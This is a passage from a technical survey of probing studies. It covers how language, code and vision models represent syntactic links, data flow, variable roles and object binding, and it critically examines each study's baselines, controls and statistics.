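where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains once $R$ is known. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence $S$ and nothing else. Processing can lose information about the label but can't add any, so

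$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$$

Two different sentences will almost never produce exactly the same vectors, so someone with unlimited computing power could work out the sentence from its vectors. No information is lost, and BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself.

The argument also applies to an untrained network that gives different sentences different vectors, and even to a single word's vector. In a model like BERT, the vector for *old* in principle determines the whole sentence, so a perfect probe could find the head of *old* without receiving the vector for *car*. Whether the information is present is therefore the wrong question to ask about a language model.

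A probe can only give a lower bound on $I(T;R)$, because an imperfect probe leaves more uncertainty than necessary. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to measure information should use the most accurate probe they can find. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it.

They also criticise control tasks. A simple lookup table solves the random tags almost perfectly, so the control mostly rewards probes for being bad at memorising. They ask why that should be a virtue, given that people learn much of a language by memorising it. This objection seems weak, because the control is meant to show whether the language model or the probe did the learning. Their stronger point is that a probe that *can* memorise random rules hasn't necessarily done so on the real task.

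Their own experiments used large probes to compare multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, in 11 languages. BERT gave more information than fastText about the type of dependency between a word and its head in every language, but the difference was never more than about 12% of the total uncertainty. This percentage understates the gain. In English, fastText reduced the uncertainty from 4.48 bits to 1.00 and BERT reduced it to 0.45, so BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that fastText left.

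For parts of speech, BERT scored below fastText in six languages. In theory this is impossible, since anyone with BERT's vector could identify the word and look up its fastText vector. It happened because real probes learn from limited data, and the label was easier to learn from fastText. Pimentel and colleagues accept that this makes ease of extraction the important question, and they call for a more rigorous definition of it. Voita and Titov's code length is one candidate, because the code gets longer when the probe needs more examples to learn the label.

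### Sentences of invented words

Information that a probe extracts easily may still not be grammar. In *the cat chases mice*, a probe could link *chases* to *mice* from the words' meanings, since cats chase mice. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) removed this kind of clue by replacing ordinary words with invented ones, in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem *Jabberwocky*. The example might become *the drine plets sloams*. The endings and the word *the* still indicate the grammar, and the correct tree is unchanged.

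They trained two kinds of probe on normal English and tested them on both versions of the same sentences, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The first was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. The second, the perceptron probe, also predicts distances between words but is trained directly to get the tree right.

With the perceptron probe, tree recovery fell by an average of 15.4 points of UUAS, the share of true links found. All three models still beat the baselines, and BERT was 20.4 points ahead of fixed word vectors combined with word positions. The structural probe's score was the correlation between predicted and true distances. BERT's lead over a baseline that uses only sentence length fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell by 77%. GPT-2 did slightly worse than a rule that links each word to the next.

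This shows that the probes had relied partly on meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell caution that it doesn't show how much syntax the models encode. Training a probe on normal text does nothing to stop it from using meaning. A probe trained on nonsense might detect structure that these probes missed, but the researchers had too few invented words to train one. The language models may also have processed the invented words poorly because they had never seen them.

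In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023), Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues avoided that last problem by making nonsense sentences from real words. Working in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian, they replaced each content word with another that occurs elsewhere in the same grammatical context. For example, they replaced a verb that takes an object only with another verb that takes one. Native speakers judged most of the sampled English, French and German sentences grammatical.

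Probe scores fell here too, but the probes kept most of their performance. Arps and colleagues conclude that the probes learn syntax independently of meaning, though "largely independently" may be fairer given the drop. The model has also learned how each real word behaves in a sentence, but not how invented words do. The loss was larger for finding heads than for naming relations, perhaps because choosing between two possible heads can depend on which combination is plausible.

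### Information the model doesn't need

Even if a probe easily reads real grammar from a model, the model may ignore that grammar when it produces its output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this by training models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The dataset included only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so knowing the tense of the main verb could not help a model choose the answer.

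In one experiment, researchers trained small networks on past-tense sentence pairs and on ordinary pairs, then probed the resulting sentence vectors for tense. For one recurrent network, probing accuracy was 82.8% after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Probing for whether the subject or object was singular or plural gave similar results. Probing accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a model needed a property for its task.

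Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks began with random word vectors, tense accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%. It was again about the same whether or not tense could help.

A sentence with a past-tense main verb can contain other verbs in the present, so distinguishing tenses might still have been somewhat useful on the restricted data. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task. They trained a network to decide whether two strings begin with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. The probe did worse on smaller networks, which suggests that networks with spare capacity keep information that training doesn't push them to discard.

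### Removing a property and watching the output

A more direct approach is to delete the property from the vectors and see how the model's predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT-base in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used from every vector, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction step.

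Removing any part of a vector can do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions. The property matters only if removing it does more damage than removing the random directions. The table shows the results for BERT's last layer, where word prediction was 94% accurate before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction after random removal |
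|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the last step of the network doesn't use. A probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy (guessing scores 59%), yet removing this information at that step didn't make the model's predictions worse. The predictions did get worse when Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and removed phrase boundaries from a middle layer.

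Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, but they show that a high probe score doesn't guarantee that removal will do much damage.

Elazar and colleagues also conclude, on thin evidence, that dependency labels are important for predicting words. To erase the labels, they removed 738 of the 768 directions in BERT-base's vectors, leaving only 30. Removing as many random directions did nearly as much damage, and exactly as much when BERT had to predict a hidden word.

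The conclusion has since gained better support. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the experiment, and this time random removal did more damage than removing dependency labels or detailed parts of speech. They then tried two more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE. For each label, mean projection takes the average vector, subtracts the average for all the other labels, and removes only the resulting direction. With 41 dependency labels, it removes 41 directions instead of more than 700. LEACE removes a similar number and provably leaves no linear information about the labels.

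Removing dependency labels by mean projection lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5%, and removing them with LEACE lowered it to 86.8%. Removing 41 random directions left it at about 94%. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the correct labels back and retrained the prediction step, accuracy recovered fully, so the missing labels can account for the drop.

This is good evidence that the last step of BERT uses something closely tied to dependency labels. That something might still be part of speech, since the two overlap heavily (a word like *the* nearly always has the same label). Because the experiment removed a label from each word separately, it shows that BERT uses the information that *car* is an object, but not that BERT uses the link between *car* and *sold*.

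Studies that intervene on syntactic structure itself have had mixed results. In 2021, for example, Tucker and colleagues used a probe to decide how to change a model's vectors. The model's behaviour changed in predictable ways, but the effects were not consistent across models or probes. Later sections discuss interventions on pairwise relations in vision models and a chess network.

### Do better probe scores mean better grammar?

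If models rely on the syntax that probes detect, we might expect models with better probe scores to make fewer grammatical mistakes. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 openly available models with up to 8 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, Gemma, RoBERTa and T5.

They measured grammar with BLiMP, a collection of 67 test sets with 1,000 sentence pairs each. One sentence in each pair is acceptable and the other contains a small error. For example, *the prints of every vase aggravate Nina* is paired with *the prints of every vase aggravates Nina*. A model gets the pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. The test sets cover 13 phenomena, such as agreement between subject and verb.

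For the probe scores, they trained three kinds of probe on the Penn Treebank:

- the structural probe of Hewitt and Manning
- a variant of it that rotates the vectors and rescales each direction, but can't mix them in any other way
- a head-word probe, which chooses each word's head and so also predicts the direction of the link

They first subtracted each word's context-free vector, to reduce the influence of its meaning. For each model, they chose the layer with the best Treebank score and applied the probe to BLiMP's acceptable sentences. Scores on BLiMP were in a similar range to those on the Treebank, so the probes had not failed on the new sentences.

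The probes' scores hardly predicted the models' grammatical accuracy. Across the 32 models, the structural probe's score explained about 5% of the variation in accuracy, the variant's score explained about 4%, and the head-word probe's score explained none of it. These relationships were not statistically significant.

For the first two probes, only one of the 13 phenomena gave a significant result. This was anaphor agreement, the choice between words such as *himself* and *herself*, where the probes explained 27% and 36% of the variation. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that even this result reflects syntax, because a control probe that should have had nothing to do with grammar explained 30% of the variation on irregular forms such as *broken*. The control probe predicted how similar two words' GloVe vectors are, and compared only words with the same part of speech. With so many combinations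 of probe and phenomenon, an occasional strong correlation is not surprising.

A whole-tree score might be too crude, since usually only one link matters for a given error. In the sentence about prints, a model that chooses *aggravate* should at least represent the link between that verb and *prints*. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used four difficult test sets, two on subject–verb agreement and two on the link between a question word and its verb. For each sentence, they checked whether the probe found the critical link and whether the model got the pair right. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40–60% of the time for most models.

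This match rate is hard to interpret by itself. If a probe finds the link in 90% of sentences and the model gets half the pairs right, the match rate has to be between 40% and 60%, whether or not the two are related. Comparing the model's accuracy with and without the link would have been more informative.

Their last test comes closer to that comparison. Within each model, they asked whether tree scores were higher for sentences the model judged correctly than for those it got wrong. At least five models showed a significant difference in only 8 of the 67 test sets.

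The comparison across models leaves room for a modest relationship between probing accuracy and grammatical performance, so it can't support Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that the first does not predict the second "at all". For the structural probe, ten extra points of UUAS were associated with 1.3 extra points on BLiMP, and the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to +3.0. But the results at all three levels are consistent, and together they are a good reason not to use a probe score as a substitute for testing a model's grammar.

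The probe results are weaker evidence about whether models use the syntax that probes find, because the study didn't change any representations. Two models could rely on syntax equally and differ only in how closely their vectors match the form a linear probe can detect. The layer where a probe works best may also not be the layer that affects the model's choice.

### Readable, readily readable and used

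A claim that a model "encodes" a relation could mean three things, each of which needs different evidence.

The weakest conclusion a successful probe supports is that the relation is readable, meaning that some probe could recover it from the vectors. Pimentel and colleagues showed that this is almost guaranteed when the input itself determines the relation. It is nearly as true of an untrained network.

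A relation is readily readable if a small probe can recover it from few examples and does clearly better than it would with context-free vectors, an untrained network or random labels. Such a result is evidence about what the model learned, because training must have arranged the information in a form that the probe can easily use. Most of the successful probes described so far support this kind of claim. The support is strong for dependency links in BERT, although the invented-word test suggests that part of the score comes from meaning. The claim always depends on the type of probe, because a relation that is easy for a bilinear probe to recover may be impossible for an additive one.

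A model uses a relation if changing that relation in the vectors changes the model's output in the way the relation predicts, and by more than an equally large random change does. No probe score can establish this. Probes could easily read phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer, but BERT did not use them there. A model could also rely on a relation stored in a form that simple probes can't read, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the relation.

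## Program code: recovering the syntax tree

Program code is the closest thing to natural language that researchers have probed for pairwise relations. Its units are also tokens, pieces of text such as `y`, `=` or `for`, and most of the models are transformers that learned to predict them. The labels are much less open to dispute than those for natural language. Linguists disagree about whether *him* in *expect him to eat* belongs with *expect* or *eat*, but a programming language's definition includes its grammar, which a program called a parser applies mechanically. Two parsers for the same language may produce trees with different amounts of detail, but both must group the terms of `a * b + c` in the same way.

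The parser outputs an abstract syntax tree (AST). For the program `y = a * b + c`, the root is an assignment, which consists of `y`, `=` and a sum. The sum consists of a product, `+` and `c`, and the product consists of `a`, `*` and `b`.

The structural probe's last step joins the closest pairs of words into a dependency tree. This works because every node in that tree is a word and has a vector. In an abstract syntax tree (AST), only the leaves are tokens, and the other nodes, such as a sum, have no token and therefore no vector. No two tokens are directly linked, so joining the closest pairs doesn't recover the tree.

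*What Do They Capture?* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) applied the structural probe to code, but only measured how closely the ranking of its predicted distances between tokens matched the ranking of the true distances in the syntax tree. On Python, the rank correlation was 0.60 for the input vectors of CodeBERT, a 12-layer model trained on code and its documentation, and 0.85 at layer 5. Context clearly helps, but a correlation between distances doesn't show that the probe can recover the tree itself.

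Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, object to using distances between vectors at all. In one function, CodeBERT's vectors for two occurrences of `a` were closer together than its vectors for `a` and `b` in the same condition, although the two occurrences of `a` were further apart in the syntax tree. This is a weak objection to the structural probe, because they measured raw distances, without the probe's matrix to filter out information about which variable a token names.

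### How AST-Probe turns a tree into numbers

In *AST-Probe*, Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022) solved the problem of the missing vectors by adapting a method for parsing English. The method describes the whole tree through the gaps between neighbouring tokens.

The procedure first makes the tree binary. A node with three parts gets an unnamed filler node, so the assignment becomes `y` plus a filler that holds `=` and the sum. A node with only one part merges with that part. For each gap, the procedure then finds the smallest node that contains the tokens on both sides, and records that node's name and its height above the tokens:

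| Gap between | Smallest node containing both | Height |
|---|---|---|
| `y` and `=` | assignment | 5 |
| `=` and `a` | filler | 4 |
| `a` and `*` | product | 2 |
| `*` and `b` | filler | 1 |
| `b` and `+` | sum | 3 |
| `+` and `c` | filler | 1 |

The procedure rebuilds the tree by cutting the line at the highest gap and repeating this on each side. The first two cuts separate `y` and then `=` from the rest. In `a * b + c`, the highest remaining gap is before the `+`, so the next cut separates `a * b` from `+ c`. Finally, deleting the fillers gives the original tree. Only the order of the heights matters, so 9, 7, 3, 1, 4, 2 would produce the same tree. A separate list records the names of nodes that contain a single token, such as a `break` that forms a whole statement.

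The probe has to predict these heights and names from the model's vectors. A matrix $B$ projects each vector into a smaller space, which Hernández López and colleagues call the syntactic subspace. For the gap between tokens $i-1$ and $i$, the estimated height is

$$\hat{d}_i = \|B(h_{i-1} - h_i)\|^2$$

This is the structural probe's formula, but it applies only to neighbouring tokens and only has to put the gaps in the right order. For any two gaps where $i$ is truly higher than $j$, the training loss is

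$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - (\hat{d}_i - \hat{d}_j)\right)$$

which is zero once the estimate for the higher gap is larger by at least 1.

To name a gap, the probe compares $B(h_{i-1} - h_i)$ with a learned vector for each possible name and picks the best match. As in the Polar Probe, this score is a sum of separate terms for the two tokens, so only the height calculation compares the tokens with each other.

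The final score is an F1 over tree nodes. A predicted node is correct if it has the right name and covers exactly the right tokens. Suppose that in `a * b + c` the probe ranks the gap after `a` above the gap before `+`. The rebuilt tree then separates `a` from `* b + c`. The names are still right, because the parser labels both sums and products as binary operators, but the tree has a node over `* b + c` instead of `a * b`. Two of the three predicted nodes are correct, and they match two of the three true nodes, so the F1 is 67.

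### What the probe recovered

The table gives F1 at each model's best layer. Each combination of model and language has its own probe, trained on 20,000 pieces of code. CodeBERTa is a smaller model with six layers, and GraphCodeBERT is a version of CodeBERT with extra training on how values move between variables. RoBERTa was trained on English text.

| Source of the vectors | Python | JavaScript | Go |
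|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT's input vectors | 35.7 | 36.6 | 45.9 |
| The same, passed through an untrained network | 37.1 | 36.4 | 46.9 |
| RoBERTa | 68.4 | 65.8 | 76.5 |
| CodeBERTa | 66.8 | 64.6 | 78.5 |
| CodeT5 | 70.2 | 67.1 | 77.9 |
| CodeBERT | 75.1 | 71.9 | 81.3 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 75.5 | 72.0 | 82.2 |

The best layers were between 4 and 8, so the syntax of code, like that of English, is easiest to recover from the middle layers. The best trained model scores 35 to 38 points higher than the untrained network, which adds almost nothing to the input vectors. This is good evidence that training made the tree easier to recover.

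Surprisingly little of this depends on training with code. RoBERTa, which was trained on English text, achieves more than 80% of GraphCodeBERT's gain over the baselines in all three languages. Its training text may have included some code from web pages, but it seems likelier that the probe relies partly on what a model can also learn from English, such as how to pair brackets and group the items between commas.

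Hernández López and colleagues also varied the size of the subspace from 8 to 512 dimensions. The probe did best with 64 to 128 dimensions, out of the 768 in the model's vectors, and they conclude that the models store syntax in a small part of their space. The drop above 128 may have more to do with the probe, though. Training forces the rows of $B$ to be perpendicular and of length 1, so the probe can leave out an unhelpful direction but can't shrink it. With all 768 dimensions, $B$ could only rotate the vectors, which leaves every distance unchanged. A probe that could rescale directions might use more of them.

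### What names and brackets already explain

CodeBERT's input vectors, used as a name-only baseline, reach about half of the best scores. This makes sense because a gap next to `=` usually belongs to an assignment, whatever the rest of the program contains.

The typical shape of code explains some more. Wan and colleagues built trees directly from CodeBERT without training a probe, and compared them with trees that split off one token at a time from the left. That rule scored 26.4, against 16.9 for random trees and 45.4 for CodeBERT. (They matched trees differently, so these scores aren't comparable with those in the table.)

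The AST-Probe experiments have no baseline for bracket matching, which is a serious omission. A few lines of code can estimate how deeply each token is nested by counting unclosed brackets. In `f(a, g(b))`, one unclosed bracket precedes `a` and two precede `b`, so `b` is deeper. CodeBERT's input vectors don't contain this information, because the vector for `)` doesn't depend on which bracket it closes. Some of the gain from context could therefore come from bracket counting.

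Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, found signs of this on other tasks. When they masked punctuation, probes on models trained on code did worse on almost every task, while masking keywords or renaming variables usually made little difference.

Expressions such as `a * b + c` would make a better test because they have no brackets, so the tree depends only on the rule that multiplication comes first. Code also makes it easy to repeat the invented-word test from the last section, because renaming every variable consistently doesn't change the tree.

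### Small models that start with the tree

*DeepCodeProbe* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) adapted AST-Probe to four much smaller models, two that detect duplicated code and two that summarise code. These models receive the code's structure as a syntax tree or a control-flow graph, which shows which step can follow which, so they don't have to work it out from text. The probe tests how much of that structure can still be read from the models' internal vectors.

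To keep the targets small, Majdinasab and colleagues skipped the binary tree. Their probe predicts each node's position, its connections to other nodes and a numerical code for its name. It isn't strictly a pairwise probe, since it reads the model's encoding of the whole input rather than the vectors of two tokens. The table gives its accuracy in percent:

| Model | Input | Position | Connections | Name |
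|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST-NN, on C | Trees of single statements | 8.7 | 8.6 | 8.7 |
| SummarizationTF | Syntax tree | 13.8 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| CodeSumDRL | Syntax tree and comments | 41.6 | 33.9 | 28.1 |
| FuncGNN | Control-flow graph | 43.4 | 98.5 | 39.3 |

Majdinasab and colleagues conclude that small models learn useful abstractions of syntax but not all of it. When the probe only had to predict whether each node has any children, accuracy on AST-NN rose to 99% for C. But if nearly all the nodes have children, always answering "yes" would do as well, and the study doesn't report that baseline. On CodeSumDRL, the probe got only 43% on the same task. If that figure counts individual nodes, it is worse than always giving the more common answer, which suggests a problem with the probe.

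FuncGNN's 98.5% is also hard to attribute to training. FuncGNN is a graph network, which computes along the connections in its input, so an untrained copy might preserve them too. Majdinasab and colleagues report probe accuracies only for trained models. Their comparison of trained and untrained models measured how similar the models' vectors were for duplicated code.

Making the models larger helped only a little. CodeSumDRL's accuracy on positions rose from 41.6% to 50.4%, then fell to 43.7% in the largest version.

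### Following a value from one variable to another

A syntax tree shows how a line of code is built, while a data-flow graph shows where its values come from. After `y = a * b + c`, the value of `y` is *computed from* `a`, `b` and `c`. If a later line prints `y`, that second `y` *comes from* the first. These links can cross many lines, and they are the closest thing in code to coreference.

Troshin and Chirkova joined the vectors of two tokens and trained a linear probe to classify the link between them as "comes from", "computed from" or none. All the models beat a baseline that gave the most common answer for those two tokens in the training data, and GraphCodeBERT did best. But GraphCodeBERT's training included predicting data-flow links, so its success doesn't show that a model learns data flow as a by-product of predicting text.

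The baseline is also weaker than it needs to be. A "comes from" link usually joins two mentions of one variable, while a random pair of tokens usually has two different names. A rule that checks whether the names match would therefore do well even on names it had never seen. Another of their tasks prevents this. They inserted a line that prints a variable somewhere after its declaration, and the probe had to predict whether the variable still existed at that point:

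- `{ int y = x; print(y); }` is valid.
- `{ int y = x; } print(y);` is an error, because `y` exists only inside the braces.

The names match in both versions, so the probe needs information about where the block ends. The models beat the baseline here too, although matching braces would be enough to solve the task.

Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, tested the same three answers without training a classifier. They grouped the joined vectors of known pairs into clusters, each with a single label, and used the clusters to label new pairs. In GraphCodeBERT's last layer, the clusters gave the right label to 94% of "comes from" pairs and 93% of "computed from" pairs, but only 71% of unlinked pairs. For the other models, accuracy on unlinked pairs was between 57% and 69%.

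If 5% of the pairs in a real program were linked, even the GraphCodeBERT clusters would produce about six false links for every true one.

Most models needed more clusters than there were labels, and Anand and colleagues infer that code models store these relations nonlinearly. That doesn't follow for data flow, which mostly links mentions of the same variable. A linear boundary on two joined vectors adds a separate score for each vector, so it can't detect whether the two match. Data flow will therefore need extra clusters however the model stores it.

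Ma and colleagues probed links between whole statements, using the edge-probing design of Tenney and colleagues. They scored the probes with a correlation coefficient that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. CodeBERT scored above 0.6 on data dependency and on control dependency, which holds when one statement decides whether another runs. All the models did worst at predicting which statement runs next, which is odd because it is usually the one on the next line. The 15-billion-parameter StarCoder and the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama had no clear advantage over models with 12 layers.

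### Variables in current models

Attention gives some reason to expect that a bilinear probe would suit the link between a variable's use and its definition. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (Zhao and Du, 2026) shows, under simplifying assumptions, that as a transformer learns this link, training pushes the matrix in the attention score towards the product of two directions, one for the use and one for the source. The matrix is not symmetric, which fits a relation that runs one way. In a small transformer trained on artificial code, attention first went to symbols such as `=` and `;`, and accuracy rose sharply when attention moved to the variables.

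A probe can still fail on a model that handles variables well. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) trained linear probes to read the value of every variable at the end of each line. The best layer gave the right digit for only 31% of assigned variables, although the model performed strongly on its task. Interventions on the model succeeded where the probes had failed. The paper concludes that the model routes information between positions as needed, rather than keeping the running table of values that the probes were meant to read.

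In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) tested five recent Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They probed for a variable's role, such as counting steps, adding up a total or keeping the largest value so far. The probe reads one vector rather than two, but the role depends on how a variable's successive values relate to one another.

Vasson and colleagues have the best controls for names in this group of studies. When one variable had a role and a similar one did not, the probes ranked the variable with the role higher about 91% of the time. On a subset of these pairs, a classifier using only the variable's name was right 60% of the time. After the researchers gave the variables neutral names, the name classifier's accuracy fell to chance, while the probes' accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

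They also edited programs so that a variable no longer played its original role. The probes scored the original above the edited version in 81–88% of cases, compared with 75% for a classifier that used the text of the code. But when used for yes-or-no classification, the probes still assigned the old role to about 70% of the edited variables. The probes apparently respond to the right change, but usually not strongly enough to alter the classification.

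The result also depends on which token's vector the probe reads. These models read from left to right, so in `total = total + x` they process the first `total` before the expression that determines its role. In one of the layers tested, probes on the variable's own token ranked the original above the edited version 50–59% of the time, close to chance, while probes at the end of the statement did so 79–92% of the time.

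Finally, Vasson and colleagues pushed some of the models' vectors along directions associated with a role while the models wrote code. This often changed the roles in the resulting program but frequently broke the program. When they counted only programs that still passed their tests, these directions had no clear overall advantage over random ones.

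## Images: which patches belong to the same object

A vision transformer splits an image into small square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Unlike a word, a patch usually means little by itself. A patch on a sheep may show only wool. To represent the sheep, the model has to connect that patch with others that look different, such as a hoof, and keep it separate from similar wool on the next sheep. Psychologists call this grouping of features into objects *binding*.

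Li and colleagues turned binding into a pairwise task by training a probe to predict whether two patches lie on the same object. The labels come from ADE20K, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. At the image size they used, each photograph has 1,369 patches, and each round of training used the pairs among 64 random patches.

### What each probe tests

Li and colleagues compared several probes, each based on a different guess about how the model might store the relation.

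| Probe | Score for patches $x$ and $y$ | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | $w \cdot x + w \cdot y + b$ | Separate scores for the patches are enough |
| Diagonal bilinear | $\sum_k w_k x_k y_k + b$ | The signal sits in particular entries of the vector |
| Full bilinear | $x^T W y + b$, with $W$ symmetric | The signal is spread over combinations of entries |
| Class, then compare | $\sum_c p_c\, q_c$ | The model recognises only what kind of thing each patch shows |

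In the last row, $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the probabilities that a linear classifier gives to class $c$ for each patch. A variant of this probe assigns each patch to an individual object instead of a class.

On DINOv2-Large, the full bilinear probe beat all the others from the middle layers onward. The additive probe's failure is weak evidence about the model, since no additive probe can detect sameness. The gap between the full and diagonal bilinear probes is more informative, but the full probe has about 525,000 free weights against the diagonal probe's 1,024, and Li and colleagues report no control task with random labels. The gap also depends on the axes, because rotating all of the model's vectors might change the diagonal probe's score a lot, while the full probe could still do equally well.

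Two things unrelated to binding lower the class probe's accuracy. First, its score can be low even when it gives two patches identical class probabilities. If it gives both a 60% chance of being dog and a 40% chance of being cat, the score is only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. Second, it was trained to name classes rather than to compare patches. Its lower accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model distinguishes two objects of the same class, and a direct test on such objects is better.

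### Accuracy compared with always answering "different"

The last column of the table gives the share of this baseline's errors that the full bilinear probe removed. The baseline is right 72.6% of the time, so for DINOv2-Large the share is $(90.2 - 72.6)/27.4$, or 64%.

| Model | Best accuracy | Depth of best layer (0–1) | Baseline errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7 | 1.00 | 51% |
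| DINOv2-Base | 87.5 | 0.82 | 54% |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2 | 0.78 | 64% |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8 | 0.77 | 59% |
| Supervised | 84.2 | 0.39 | 42% |
| CLIP | 82.9 | 0.65 | 38% |
| MAE | 76.3 | 0.13 | 14% |

DINOv2 learned to produce matching outputs for different views of one image, the supervised model learned to name the main object, and CLIP learned to match images with captions. MAE (a masked autoencoder) learned to fill in hidden parts of an image. Li and colleagues conclude that binding comes from particular kinds of training, because MAE has a similar architecture but shows little binding. MAE's trained probe did worse than a baseline rule with a single distance threshold, which reached 77.2%.

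The comparison between models isn't quite fair, though. CLIP, for example, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so Li and colleagues enlarged each photograph and cut it into pieces of that size. CLIP processed each piece separately, even when two patches of the same object fell into different pieces, while DINOv2 processed the whole photograph at once.

MAE also did much better in another test. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, showed people photographs with two dots and asked whether both dots were on the same object. The distances between the dots were the same for both answers. People were right 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers trained a small network on about 30,000 similar trials to answer the same question from a model's last-layer vectors at the two dots. It reached 91.9% with DINOv3,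 89.0% with DINOv2 and 80.7% with MAE, but only 72.2% and 70.6% with two supervised transformers.

So the DINO models still beat supervised models when the probe and the choice of pairs change, but MAE no longer comes last. Adeli and colleagues also used smaller models, so it is hard to say which difference between the studies matters most.

### The binding subspace

Li and colleagues assume that each patch's vector is a sum, $h = f + b$, where $f$ describes what the patch shows and $b$ marks the object it belongs to. The full bilinear probe gives them a way to look for $b$, because any symmetric $W$ can be rewritten as

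$$x^T W y = \sum_k s_k\, (w_k \cdot x)(w_k \cdot y), \qquad s_k = \pm 1$$

For each direction $w_k$ in a set, the probe measures both patches along that direction and multiplies the two results. Two patches on the same side of zero get a higher score if $s_k = 1$ and a lower score if $s_k = -1$. A penalty on large weights during training favors probes that use few directions. Li and colleagues call the span of these directions the binding subspace.

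Li and colleagues also looked for the binding signal without a probe, using four identical pictures of a red car, A to D, with the patch grid in the same position on each. Corresponding patches on A and B look the same, so subtracting their vectors should cancel $f$ and leave roughly $b_B - b_A$. The differences B−A, C−A and D−A formed three clearly separate clusters along the three directions in which they varied most. Li and colleagues conclude that the binding signal is low-dimensional.

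That conclusion is too strong for this experiment. The centres of any three clusters lie in a plane, so three tight clusters will always look low-dimensional. The cars were also in different places, and Li and colleagues prove that only position can distinguish identical patches. The clusters might therefore encode only where each car is, not which patches form a car. Comparing patches on different cars with patches the same distance apart on a single large object would help to separate these explanations.

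Another test image contained two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The probe grouped patches with similar surfaces in early layers, patches of the same object in middle layers, and patches of all the red cars in the last layers. A patch's position became much harder to read around layer 21 of 24. Li and colleagues suggest that the model uses position to separate objects and then discards it to make room for meaning.

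### Shuffling the signal

To test whether the signal matters, Li and colleagues changed the binding part of the vectors at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. In one experiment, they shuffled it among an image's patches. In the other, they used the objects' true outlines to move each patch's binding part towards its object's average.

They then trained new linear classifiers to mark out regions by class (semantic segmentation) or by individual object (instance segmentation). Each score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions, as a percentage of the area the two cover together. They also measured DINOv2's training loss, where lower is better.

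| Binding part of the vectors | By class | By object | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44.1 | 35.1 | 0.618 |
| Half shuffled | 41.0 | 31.4 | 0.659 |
| Fully shuffled | 39.2 | 28.2 | 0.675 |
| Halfway to the object's average | 44.9 | 36.4 | – |
| Replaced by the object's average | 43.6 | 37.0 | – |

After full shuffling, the score by object fell 20% and the score by class fell 11%, as we would expect if this part of the vector helps to separate individuals. But shuffling any large part of a vector does damage, and Li and colleagues did not shuffle an equally large random part for comparison. When Elazar and colleagues removed dependency labels from BERT, a random control of the same size did nearly as much damage. The improvement from averaging isn't surprising either, because the averages contain the correct outlines.

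The segmentation scores also come from newly trained classifiers, so they measure what the vectors contain rather than what DINOv2 uses. The training loss is closer to a test of use, and it rose by 9%, but again there was no random control. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on later tasks. The evidence from attention is also inconclusive. In the two examples they show, the correlation between attention and the probe's score was 0.16 and 0.20, which accounts for 3–4% of the variation in attention.

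### Distance, size and class

In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Mayank Singal trained new probes on DINOv2-Large and DINOv3-Large to measure how the same-object signal weakens with distance. Singal used equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs.

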